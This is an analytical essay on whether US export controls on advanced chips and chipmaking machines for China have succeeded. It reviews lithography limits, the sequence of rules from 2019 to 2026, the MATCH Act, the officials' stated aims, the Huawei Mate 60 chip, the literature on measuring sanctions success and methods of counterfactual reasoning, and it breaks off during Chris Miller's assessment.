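# Did the chip export controls succeed? Judging a strategy whose result depends on later technology

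## The chip controls and the question of their success

An export control is a legal restriction on selling certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or firms. Since 2019 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, and it has pressed the Netherlands and Japan, which supply many of those machines, to do the same. American officials have given mainly military reasons, but much of the argument concerns artificial intelligence, because developers train and run the strongest AI systems on very large numbers of advanced chips.

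As of 2026, people who know the chip controls well disagree about whether they have succeeded. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* points to Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough computing power. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at a fifth of the earlier daily number after demand overwhelmed its servers. Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* argues, in effect, that every restriction gives China another reason to build what it cannot buy, and that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has already pushed foreign machines past their rated limits to make chips that the controls should have prevented. Castro, in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, also thinks the controls increasingly undermine the American lead they are supposed to protect.

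The two camps agree on much of the record. Foreign Policy in Focus acknowledges that the controls delayed China's access to the most advanced manufacturing by several years. Asia Society acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have built globally competitive models with a fraction of the American computing power. They disagree about whether China's costly workarounds will stay costly and whether a few years of delay will have brought any benefit. "Working", "failing" and "backfiring" all describe a process that is still under way.

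Other writers say explicitly that the answer depends on the future. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) grants that a strict blockade might have made sense if superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks, was only a few years off and needed chips that only America had. It favoured looser controls because it judged that AI progress had reached a plateau. That premise has not held up, since AI advanced quickly through the rest of 2026, so a reader could accept the article's reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) denies that there is a race with a finish line. *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the idea that America and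 its allies could significantly slow China's chipmaking "a hypothesis—nothing more".

### From light to computing power

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine uses light and a set of lenses or mirrors to print a shrunken copy of a plate's pattern onto the film. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material beneath or deposit new material on top. An advanced chip has dozens of these layers.

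How fine a pattern the machine can print in one exposure follows from a textbook formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can push down to 0.25 and no further. A DUV immersion machine, the older generation of advanced lithography machine, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and puts a film of water between lens and wafer to raise NA to 1.35. That gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. An EUV machine uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, and even with a lower NA of 0.33 it prints lines at a half-pitch of roughly 13 nanometres. (Labels such as "7-nanometre" name a generation of chips and no longer measure any particular feature on them.)

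A fab without EUV machines can still get below the DUV limit by splitting one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and printing them in turn on the same layer. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre-class chips this way. But every extra pass takes up machine time, adds etching steps and creates another chance of misalignment, so fewer chips on each wafer are usable. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that the yield, or share of usable chips, is about 40 per cent with this approach, against the usual 80. For the next generation, the 5-nanometre class, Asia Society reports that SMIC's process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than that of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and has about a third of the yield. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China. It also makes most of the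 world's DUV machines.

Compute is the amount of AI computing capacity that a country or firm can use, often counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Lithography affects both the number of working chips a fab makes and the performance of each chip, and these effects multiply. For example, two fabs might each process 1,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 large AI chips on each wafer. If the first has a yield of 80 per cent and the second 40 per cent, they make 48,000 and 24,000 working chips. If the second fab's older process also halves the performance of each chip, that fab adds only a quarter as much compute as the first. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside them) and specialised packaging, and Asia Society judges that China is short of both.

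A country can also get compute without making chips, by importing them, smuggling them, or renting time on data centres abroad. The controls therefore cover both chips and the machines used to make them. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips cuts China's supply of compute almost at once, while a ban on lithography machines limits what Chinese fabs can make years later.

### From the Dutch licence to the reversals of 2025 and 2026

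The earliest step was the first Trump administration's effort to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, a sale for which ASML held a Dutch licence. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019. Alper and colleagues found no new licence in the Dutch foreign ministry's public database for the next eight weeks, when the ministry would normally have considered a renewal. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China ever since.

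Also in 2019, the United States put Huawei, the telecoms company that now designs China's best-known AI chips, on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply a company on that list. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* dates the listing of SMIC to 2020 and of the memory maker YMTC to 2022.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls from named firms to all of China, in a rule analysed in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). The rule banned anyone from supplying leading-edge GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, to anyone in China without an American licence, which BIS said it would refuse by default. The ban covered chips made in Taiwan because BIS's "foreign direct product rule" claims jurisdiction over goods made with American equipment,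 and every fab in the world uses some. The October rule also stopped American toolmakers from shipping certain equipment for logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or beyond, and it cut off American parts for China's own toolmakers. American citizens and companies could no longer service advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. The rule also covered supercomputers and 28 companies that had supported the Chinese military's computing. Earlier administrations had tried to keep China a few generations behind, whereas Rasser and Wolf described the new aim as freezing China's capabilities in place.

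America's allies were slower to act. According to Rasser and Wolf, Tokyo Electron of Japan and the Dutch firm ASM International could produce substitutes for the banned American tools within months. Japanese and Dutch engineers could also still repair machines that Americans no longer serviced. In 2023 the Dutch government widened its ban to top-end DUV machines, and Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chip technology. BIS tightened its own rules on 17 October 2023 and again in December 2024. According to *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an unsigned web page and a weak source, the December round listed about 140 more firms, covered 24 types of tools and limited high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms meanwhile bought what they still could. Hindustan Times puts their share of ASML's equipment sales at about 15 per cent in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. It also cites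 an estimate that Chinese fabs now hold at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

The American government then loosened its chip controls and later partly tightened them again. In May 2025 the second Trump administration repealed a four-month-old Biden-era rule that had sorted countries into tiers of access to AI chips. It relicensed the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 it approved the much stronger H200. Brookings lists three conditions: exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, sellers had to check who the buyers were, and the government took 25 per cent of the price. Beijing then resisted the sales, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to the ten Chinese companies Washington had cleared to buy them. Eastland's *US Congress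 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia later told investors it had stopped selling H200s under licence, though less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from using clusters of chips large enough to train advanced models.

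The equipment rules changed much less. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from June 2026, found no substantive update to the American controls on chips or chipmaking tools since December 2024. The controls are therefore several policies that did not move in the same direction, and a verdict on the EUV ban does not necessarily apply to the chip sales.

### The MATCH Act

The bill now before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would write the equipment controls into statute. ChinaTalk stresses that no later president could then withdraw them alone. The bill would also press allies to adopt the same restrictions. It mainly targets the remaining DUV immersion machines and the servicing of tools in Chinese fabs, where ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to maintain equipment and American firms are not.

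Members of both chambers introduced the bill in April 2026. The House version, set out in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give officials 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that China and the other listed countries (Iran, North Korea and Russia) do not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Allies would have 240 days to impose equivalent controls, with one possible extension of 60 days. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that ally's exports, and it could claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine with American content. Existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban on equipment, and the act would lapse after five years. The Senate version would give allies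 only 150 days, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published by Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the bill.

Supporters and opponents both argue from forecasts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes Brian Mast predicting that without the chipmaking tools the bill would restrict, China will probably be unable to make its own chips "for years to come". An article in the Hindustan Times predicts that the bill will speed up Chinese alternatives and hurt Western toolmakers, which fund research partly from Chinese sales. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The bill would also squeeze the supply of cars and household electronics, which use 28-nanometre chips, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of those chips.

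European governments also object on grounds of sovereignty. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

The bill is not yet law. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that senators planned to fold it into the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to track where chips go. Eastland reported in early December that Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose consent the sponsors needed, had agreed to keep all three in the final defence package. A late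 change would let toolmakers service restricted machines in China with American permission, which earlier wording would have banned outright. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### What a verdict has to specify

To call a policy a success is to compare two histories. One is what happened. The other is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a stated alternative policy. At any date t,

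effect of the controls at t = outcome at t with the controls − outcome at t under the alternative

where the outcome might be, say, China's compute as a share of America's. The word "stated" matters. The controls as they were could look good against no controls at all and poor against a version in which the Dutch and Japanese had joined in October 2022.

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* therefore warns against reading much into anecdotes. It notes that Chinese firms came to lead in solar panels and electric cars, and that many of the Chinese staff Tesla first trained went on to work for Chinese rivals. CSIS does not claim that export controls would have prevented this. But the growth of China's chip-tool industry under controls does not by itself prove that the controls caused it, since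 other Chinese industries grew without any.

The evaluation date, t in the formula, is the date at which the effects are counted. Choosing a different date can change the answer even if the facts and the aim stay the same. In February 2023 SMIC warned that a new plant might start mass production one or two quarters late because it could not get key equipment, and the controls seemed to be working. Later that year Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, well past the generation at which officials had meant to stop China, and the controls seemed to have gaps. By 2026 David Dai of the broker Bernstein, quoted in Hindustan Times, thought that Chinese chipmakers could not shrink their chips any further with the machines they had. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw the 2022 and 2023 rules, spoke of achieving much of the plan in "five or six years", which puts her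 evaluation date near the end of the decade. When the evaluation date is in the future, both terms in the formula are forecasts.

It also matters whether someone judges the controls before or after the result is known. Rasser and Wolf judged the October 2022 rule only two months after it was issued. They considered the case for waiting, which was that the compute needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months, so a later ban might have hurt more. But they also noted that another country's technology is hard to forecast and that researchers might find ways to train models with less compute. They accepted that the rule would strengthen Beijing's wish for home-made chips, and they called the chance of foreign firms designing American content out of their products a calculated risk. On balance they thought the administration had the timing right. Someone judging afterwards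 has evidence that Rasser and Wolf lacked, such as the Huawei phone, and is answering the different question of how things turned out. That question can still be only partly answered for the October 2022 rule and cannot yet be answered for the MATCH Act.

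## What the controls were meant to achieve

Whether the chip controls succeeded depends on what they were meant to achieve. Within three weeks in the autumn of 2022, American officials stated several goals, some much more ambitious than others.

### The official reasons

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the most ambitious aim in a speech on 16 September 2022, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022). He said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He thought this was no longer enough, and that in advanced logic and memory chips America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also said that year's controls on Russia had forced the Russians to put chips from dishwashers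 into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could prevent an adversary from gaining new abilities and, over time, wear down those it already had.

The October rule came three weeks later. In *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), the law firm Covington treated it as the approach Sullivan had previewed. But the reasons BIS gave in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) were narrower. BIS said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and watch its own citizens. It wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips, and its further development of AI, for uses that harmed American security and foreign policy.

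Read literally, this leaves civilian uses alone, but the rule restricted them too. BIS explained that Chinese policy deliberately merges civilian research with the arms industry, so an American exporter often cannot tell which goods will end up in a weapon. It therefore required a licence for supporting the most advanced Chinese chipmaking even when the exporter could not establish the end use. BIS added that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself be contrary to American interests, which made domestic chipmaking a target too.

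BIS set thresholds of 16/14 nanometres for logic chips, an 18-nanometre half-pitch for DRAM (working memory) and 128 layers for NAND (storage), according to the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Crossing a threshold triggers a licence requirement, but the controls don't guarantee that no Chinese fab will ever cross it.

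Outside analysts attributed larger ambitions to the administration. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists stopping China from developing its own chipmaking tools among the strategic goals. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* says the administration also wanted to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nanometres, by withholding spare parts, software updates and maintenance until fabs had to close their advanced lines or convert them to older chips.

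The controls therefore had four aims: limiting military use, slowing Chinese AI, stopping Chinese fabs from making advanced chips, and keeping the largest possible lead. These are connected, because AI runs on chips and weapons use AI, but one can succeed while another fails. For example, China could build excellent missiles with old chips, or make advanced chips at home but too few to train a leading AI model. Each aim needs its own evidence. BIS published numbers only for the chip generations, so the other entries below describe what each aim would require.

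| Aim | Measure | Comparison | Threshold for failure | Evaluation date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit military use | Restricted chips in weapons, weapons design and surveillance | The same programmes with free access to chips | Useful numbers of restricted chips reach them; no official figure | When the systems enter service, often many years later |
| Slow AI development | China's compute, and how far its best models trail | Chinese AI with free access to chips | China trails by no more than it would have anyway | When developers train and deploy the models |
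| Stop advanced chipmaking | Most advanced generation in production, with volume and yield | The published lines, such as 16/14 nm for logic | Sustained production beyond the line | From the first confirmed product |
| Keep the largest possible lead | Distance in generations, years or compute | The best policy available | None | None |

The chipmaking aim is the easiest to check, because anyone can buy a Chinese phone and take its processor apart, while outsiders cannot do the same with a Chinese missile. This may be part of why so much of the argument about the controls focuses on which generation of chip SMIC has reached, although that generation matters mainly for what it lets China do.

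### A target without a minimum

The old sliding scale set a minimum lead. If that minimum was two generations, a rival only one generation behind had breached it. In September 2022, *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones 2022) reported that TSMC and Samsung had made 5-nanometre chips since 2020 and were moving into 3-nanometre production, while SMIC had a 7-nanometre-class process. The lead was therefore one generation in full production and nearly two if the coming 3-nanometre chips are counted. An official applying the old standard could have said that the lead was at its minimum or just below it.

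Sullivan's new standard cannot be checked this way. The old aim was an American lead of at least two generations, while the new aim is the largest lead that any available policy would produce. Nobody can observe the lead under policies that governments did not adopt, so the size of the actual lead cannot by itself show whether the controls met the new aim. If the lead shrinks from five years to three, a defender of the controls can answer that it would otherwise have shrunk to one. A critic can likewise discount growth to seven years by arguing that another policy could have produced a lead of ten.

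The word "possible" also implies an unstated limit on cost. A complete trade embargo might have widened the lead further, and Sullivan did not call for one, so he must have considered some costs too high. Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, finds the same gap in the military doctrine that more force is always better, which gives planners no way to tell how much is enough. He prefers the economic rule of continuing until the next step costs as much as it gains. That rule would show when to stop tightening the controls, but someone would first have to put a value on an extra year of lead.

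Whether America's lead has grown also depends on how it is measured. Suppose American compute grows from 10 units to 100 while China's grows from 2 to 30. The gap widens from 8 units to 70, but the ratio falls from 5 to 3.3. An official could cite the gap and a critic could cite the ratio and reach the opposite verdict, though both numbers are correct. The aim also changes from one administration to the next. The approval of H200 sales in December 2025 is hard to reconcile with keeping the largest possible lead.

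### The Mate 60

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, the phone with SMIC's 7-nanometre chip, on 29 August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon had designed the chip. The phone brought Huawei back into the 5G market, from which earlier controls had largely shut it out. In early 2023 the company had hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with the 240 million it sold in 2019.

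CSIS quotes Chinese state media as saying that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". Members of Congress also judged that the controls were not working, but they wanted stricter ones. In a letter to BIS of 14 September, the chairs of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) and several other panels took the phone as a sign that someone had broken the rules, and blamed BIS for writing and enforcing them badly. They demanded that BIS revoke every licence for Huawei and SMIC, cut both companies off from American goods, and pursue criminal charges against their executives.

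Raimondo disagreed at first. On 19 September she told a House hearing that the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale" (*US has no evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes*, Shepardson, 2023). A month later, according to The Standard's *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt*, she called reports of the breakthrough "incredibly disturbing" and asked the Senate for more enforcement tools. The economics writer Noah Smith noted in his newsletter Noahpinion that supporters of much tighter controls and opponents of any controls agreed that the chip was a heavy blow to Biden's policy.

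Fairly good evidence from before October 2022 helps establish how much of the breakthrough was new. In March 2020, Gu rejected reports that SMIC was preparing a 7-nanometre process, arguing in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm* that they relied on SMIC's own flattering comparisons with its rivals. In July 2022, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, examined the processor of a MinerVa Bitcoin-mining machine and reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have made the chip with 7-nanometre technology. TechInsights later compared the chip with TSMC's and confirmed the finding.

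A month before the October rule, Jones examined doubts about whether SMIC's process should be called 7-nanometre. The spacings between the chip's features were no finer than in TSMC's 10-nanometre process, which counts against the label. But SMIC had used a more compact cell design and fitted about 89 million transistors into each square millimetre, very close to the first 7-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Jones called it a 7-nanometre "class" process, which seems right, since density is most of what a new generation is meant to deliver.

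It is less certain when SMIC started selling 7-nanometre chips. CSIS says it was selling them by July 2022 and perhaps a year earlier. The earlier date comes from MinerVa, the customer, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently. Sources also disagree about which process SMIC used. SemiAnalysis called it N+2, SMIC's name for the process behind the Huawei chip, which would mean the phone used a process already on sale before the rule. CSIS and Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, call it N+1, the generation before, and they are probably right, since Clarke was reporting TechInsights' own classification.

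A Bitcoin chip is much easier to make than a phone processor. MinerVa's measured only 19.3 square millimetres, and such chips don't need the dense memory that a phone processor does. Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, a TechInsights note, expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited. Before October 2022, SMIC had most of the equipment and a working 7-nanometre process for simple chips, and it had been developing N+2 since at least early 2020. After that, it learned to make a complicated chip well enough to use in a phone sold to the public. The controls did not prevent this, though CSIS notes that it depended more on practice with tools SMIC already had than on new ones.

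### The phone under each aim

The phone is evidence that the controls fell short of their aim of stopping advanced chipmaking. Its processor is well past the 16/14-nanometre line, and CSIS concludes that SMIC's best technology advanced even though the administration had meant to push it back. The memory maker YMTC, however, abandoned plans for a 232-layer storage chip, though CSIS thought this might be temporary.

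Some of the failure was due to an older policy. When the first Trump administration restricted SMIC in December 2020, it told officials to presume denial only for goods "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Almost no tool fits that description. Industry sources told CSIS that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its 14-nanometre equipment for the next generation. So suppliers could truthfully say that their machines were not uniquely required, and they often got their licences. The Japanese controls began only in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, with some deliveries allowed until the end of the year. The phone is therefore evidence about the American controls of 2020 and 2022, and hardly at all about the joint policy with the allies.

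For the AI aim, Raimondo's question about scale is a good one, and CSIS's figures allow a rough answer. One industry source put SMIC's combined 14- and 7-nanometre capacity at 35,000 wafers a month, about a third of it at 7 nanometres. With CSIS's assumption of 550 phone chips per wafer and a yield of about 50 per cent, that gives

35,000 × ⅓ × 550 × 0.5 ≈ 3.2 million chips a month,

or some 38 million a year. This would be enough for Huawei to return to the market, and about a sixth of what it sold in 2019. AI chips are much larger, so fewer fit on a wafer and a defect spoils more silicon. CSIS calculated that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year even at low yields, but it assumed that SMIC would devote a full 35,000 wafers a month to them, three times the 7-nanometre capacity its source described. Makers of AI chips also tend to adopt a new generation about two years after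 phone makers. A phone in 2023 was thus an early warning about Chinese AI hardware in 2025 and later, and it could not settle how much the controls had slowed Chinese AI.

Limited production is less reassuring if the aim is to limit military use. A weapons programme may need far fewer chips than a phone maker, so an expensive process with a poor yield could still supply it. CSIS thought that SMIC's new abilities would inevitably reach the Chinese military if they had not already. Smith, however, argues that nobody knows how much modern weapons depend on the newest chips. A country might do well with masses of missiles and drones that run on old ones. He also recalls that the Soviet Union copied advanced American chips but could not make them reliably in large batches, which limited its supply for precision weapons. Nobody could tell from the phone which chips were in Chinese weapons.

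TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nanometres by 2018, five years before the phone, but CSIS still thought the gap between China's best technology and the world's had shrunk. Jones's article predates the October rule, so its forecast offers another comparison. He considered a second-generation 7-nanometre process a reasonable goal for SMIC in 2023, and expected anything more advanced to be expensive and constrained without EUV machines. SMIC met that goal on schedule, which suggests, though from only one forecast, that the October controls neither delayed this milestone much nor sped it up in their first year.

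### Counting successes in economic sanctions

Scholars have argued for decades about how to measure the success of economic pressure, mostly in debates over sanctions. The best-known collection of cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, whose third edition (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174. The dispute began with earlier editions. In the 1990 edition, Hufbauer, Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 episodes since 1914, about one in three, which made sanctions look like a credible alternative to war.

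*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examined the same 40 successes and accepted 5. Pape judged that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. He found no evidence in 8 that the target had made the concession demanded, and he classed 6 as not economic sanctions and 3 as unclear. The disagreement was partly about the facts of the cases and partly about the definition of success. Pape counted a success only if sanctions had made a government change its political behaviour without the help of force.

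The counts of 40 and 5 successful sanctions are of little use for judging the chip controls. Pape separates sanctions, which press a government to change its behaviour, from economic warfare, which weakens an adversary's economy to weaken its armed forces. A strategic embargo is a form of economic warfare that withholds critical goods to prevent or delay military improvements. The chip controls fit that description best. BIS set no demand that China could meet to have the October rule removed, so there is no concession to look for. A strategic embargo can succeed by causing delay, whereas Pape counts a sanction as a failure if the target suffers for years but concedes nothing.

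The political scientist David Baldwin wrote that sanctions partly succeed if they impose costs on a target that refuses to comply. Pape objected that sanctions could never fail by this definition, because they always cost the target something, so the claim that they succeeded could not be tested. The same objection applies to the goal of "as large of a lead as possible".

Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. An adversary buys a bullet, and you buy a bulletproof vest. If the vest was expensive, the bullet was a good investment even if it never hits anybody. Chinese subsidies for domestic chipmaking, which CSIS put at more than $100 billion, could count as the price of such a vest. Unlike a vest, though, a chip industry also makes products to sell, so some of the spending that the controls provoked may become an asset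 for China. CSIS also notes that some of the subsidies were planned before 2018.

Baldwin mainly argues that a policy should be compared with its alternatives on both costs and chances of success. A success rate of 35 per cent is less discouraging beside the estimates for starting a war, which range from 40 to 72 per cent, because wars cost far more. A policy with a poor chance of success is still worth choosing if every other option has a worse one. For the Mate 60, the fact that SMIC made the chip is therefore not enough to judge the controls. The comparison also requires an estimate of what SMIC would have made by August 2023 under another policy that Washington could realistically have adopted, such as controls that took effect together with the Dutch and Japanese ones.

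Baldwin also warns against changing the goal afterwards. Someone who wants to cross a river and then decides to stay on this side has not succeeded. He notes that politicians have reason to announce smaller aims than they hold, so that they can claim victory later, and that scholars should judge them by their real aims. Most goals are means to something else, so he accepts that it can be sensible to give up a goal that no longer serves the larger purpose, but giving it up is different from achieving it.

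Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, argues that the controls were meant to freeze China at 14 nanometres and that this was unrealistic because SMIC was already past it. She proposes judging them instead by how well they impede Chinese progress, and so calls the Mate 60 a win for the United States, because SMIC's yields were still low and its volumes probably small. She is right that the original aim was unrealistic, and the evidence from the Bitcoin chip supports this, but it also means that the aim failed. Impeding progress is a weaker aim with no stated minimum, so almost any difficulty at SMIC would satisfy it.

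Still, she gave one checkable marker when she wrote in December 2023 that it would be far more alarming if SMIC were pursuing 5-nanometre chips. By 2026 SMIC had a 5-nanometre-class process, though with high costs and poor yields, according to Asia Society. By that marker, there is more reason to worry now than there was in 2023.

Smith's defence of the controls is looser. He calls them an evolving process and suggests that the Huawei chip may help them by showing Washington where the loopholes are. That may be true, but if a Chinese breakthrough counts as useful feedback, it is hard to think of an event that would count against the policy. Critics can change the aim too. Those who say "extreme suppression" has failed because one phone has a 7-nanometre chip assume that the controls were supposed to stop Chinese chipmaking altogether, which is a broader aim than BIS claimed in 2022 or CSIS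 attributed to it.

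## What would have happened without the controls

Every claim about what the controls achieved depends on a comparison with an imagined history in which American policy was different. Writers rarely describe that history in full, which would mean specifying the policy that replaces the real one, the date of the change, and everything that stays the same. CSIS dates the present era of chip controls to April 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. A history with "no controls" could therefore diverge from the real one in 2018, 2019 or 2022.

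| Alternative policy | Date of the change | Kept as it was | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chip controls on China at all | April 2018 | China's own plans and subsidies | Washington would need a different view of China, which would change much else |
| The EUV sale goes ahead and all other controls follow | July 2019 | Huawei's listing and the October 2022 rule | Later controls might have made the machine hard to use |
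| A ban on machines but free sale of chips | October 2022 | Controls on lithography | BIS wanted to limit Chinese AI, so it would need another aim |
| The October rule with the Dutch and Japanese on board | October 2022 | China's wish to buy foreign machines | Longer talks would have warned Chinese buyers |

There is some evidence for the last row, which covers what earlier and tighter controls would have done. CSIS reports that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International expected Chinese chipmakers to buy fewer machines soon, because they were struggling to "digest" those they had already bought. American toolmakers also moved shipments abroad. Their sales to China were about 1.1 times America's exports of such equipment to China in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way around controls that applied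 only to goods leaving American soil. A rule without these gaps would probably have left Chinese fabs with fewer machines, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

### Tests for an imagined history

*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) describes two ways to check whether something caused a result. A researcher can imagine the same case without the supposed cause, or find similar real cases that lack it. Imagined cases are hard to verify, and real ones may differ in other ways that affect the result. Writers on the chip controls use both methods, imagining a Chinese chipmaker with EUV machines or pointing to China's success in solar panels.

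Fearon's main test for imagined cases is "cotenability", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which requires the imagined change to be compatible with the facts and theories used in the rest of the argument. A well-known failure is the economist Robert Fogel's estimate of how the American economy would have grown without railways. According to Levy (2015), *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Fogel supposed that other technologies, including the car, would have developed in place of railways. But an economy with the technology to make cars could also have made trains. Fearon expects particular policy decisions to pass this test more easily than large causes such as nationalism, because leaders often considered another choice, and one can imagine them making it without changing much else.

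Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed a longer list of tests in 1996:

- **Clarity.** The writer says exactly what changes and which outcome it affects. "China would be ahead by now" fails, since it doesn't say in what.
- **Cotenability.** The steps of the argument are consistent with one another and with the imagined change.
- **Minimal rewrite.** The story alters as few well-established historical facts as possible.
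- **Theory.** The steps agree with well-established theory.
- **Statistics.** They also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
- **Projectability.** The general claims behind the story have other consequences that someone can check in the real world.

Levy adds that predictions become less reliable the further they run from the point of change, and that a writer should test a counterfactual against its rivals. Later events may also return history to its old course. He cites Frank Harvey's argument that the United States would probably have invaded Iraq even if Al Gore had won the 2000 election. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, objects that a counterfactual need not always change as little history as possible, since a far-fetched change can still reveal a cause. He also doubts that prediction can separate good theories from bad ones in time to be useful, and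 prefers to map several possible histories under several theories. That seems sensible for the chip controls, because the theories conflict and the decisions can't be put off until the conflict is resolved.

In *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, Balke and Pearl (2013) illustrate a computational version of the method with the example of a firing squad. A captain gives the signal, a rifleman called Bob fires along with the others, and the prisoner dies. To find what would have happened if Bob had not fired, they first infer from the observed facts that the captain gave the signal. They then force Bob not to fire, keep the signal as it was, and work out the consequences. The other riflemen still shoot and the prisoner still dies. This avoids the common mistake of reasoning backwards that if Bob did not fire, the captain gave no signal, so the prisoner lived.

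The same mistake is easy to make with the EUV licence. If the Dutch government had renewed it in 2019, that would not have meant Washington had stopped worrying about Chinese chips. US officials had lobbied the Dutch prime minister to block the machine, and they could have turned to other tools if that had failed.

### SMIC with EUV machines

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller argues that without the controls, ASML would have completed a planned sale to SMIC. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more, and the Chinese government would have increased its investment. SMIC would then probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel. Western firms would have invested less, expecting SMIC to drive down their profits.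 EUV machines would also have helped CXMT, China's leading maker of high-bandwidth memory.

Miller then assesses the controls in three parts.

**Chipmaking.** He thinks the controls on machines slowed China a great deal. An American official told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024. Until 2024, a shell company illegally obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from TSMC in Taiwan, which made TSMC Huawei's largest supplier.

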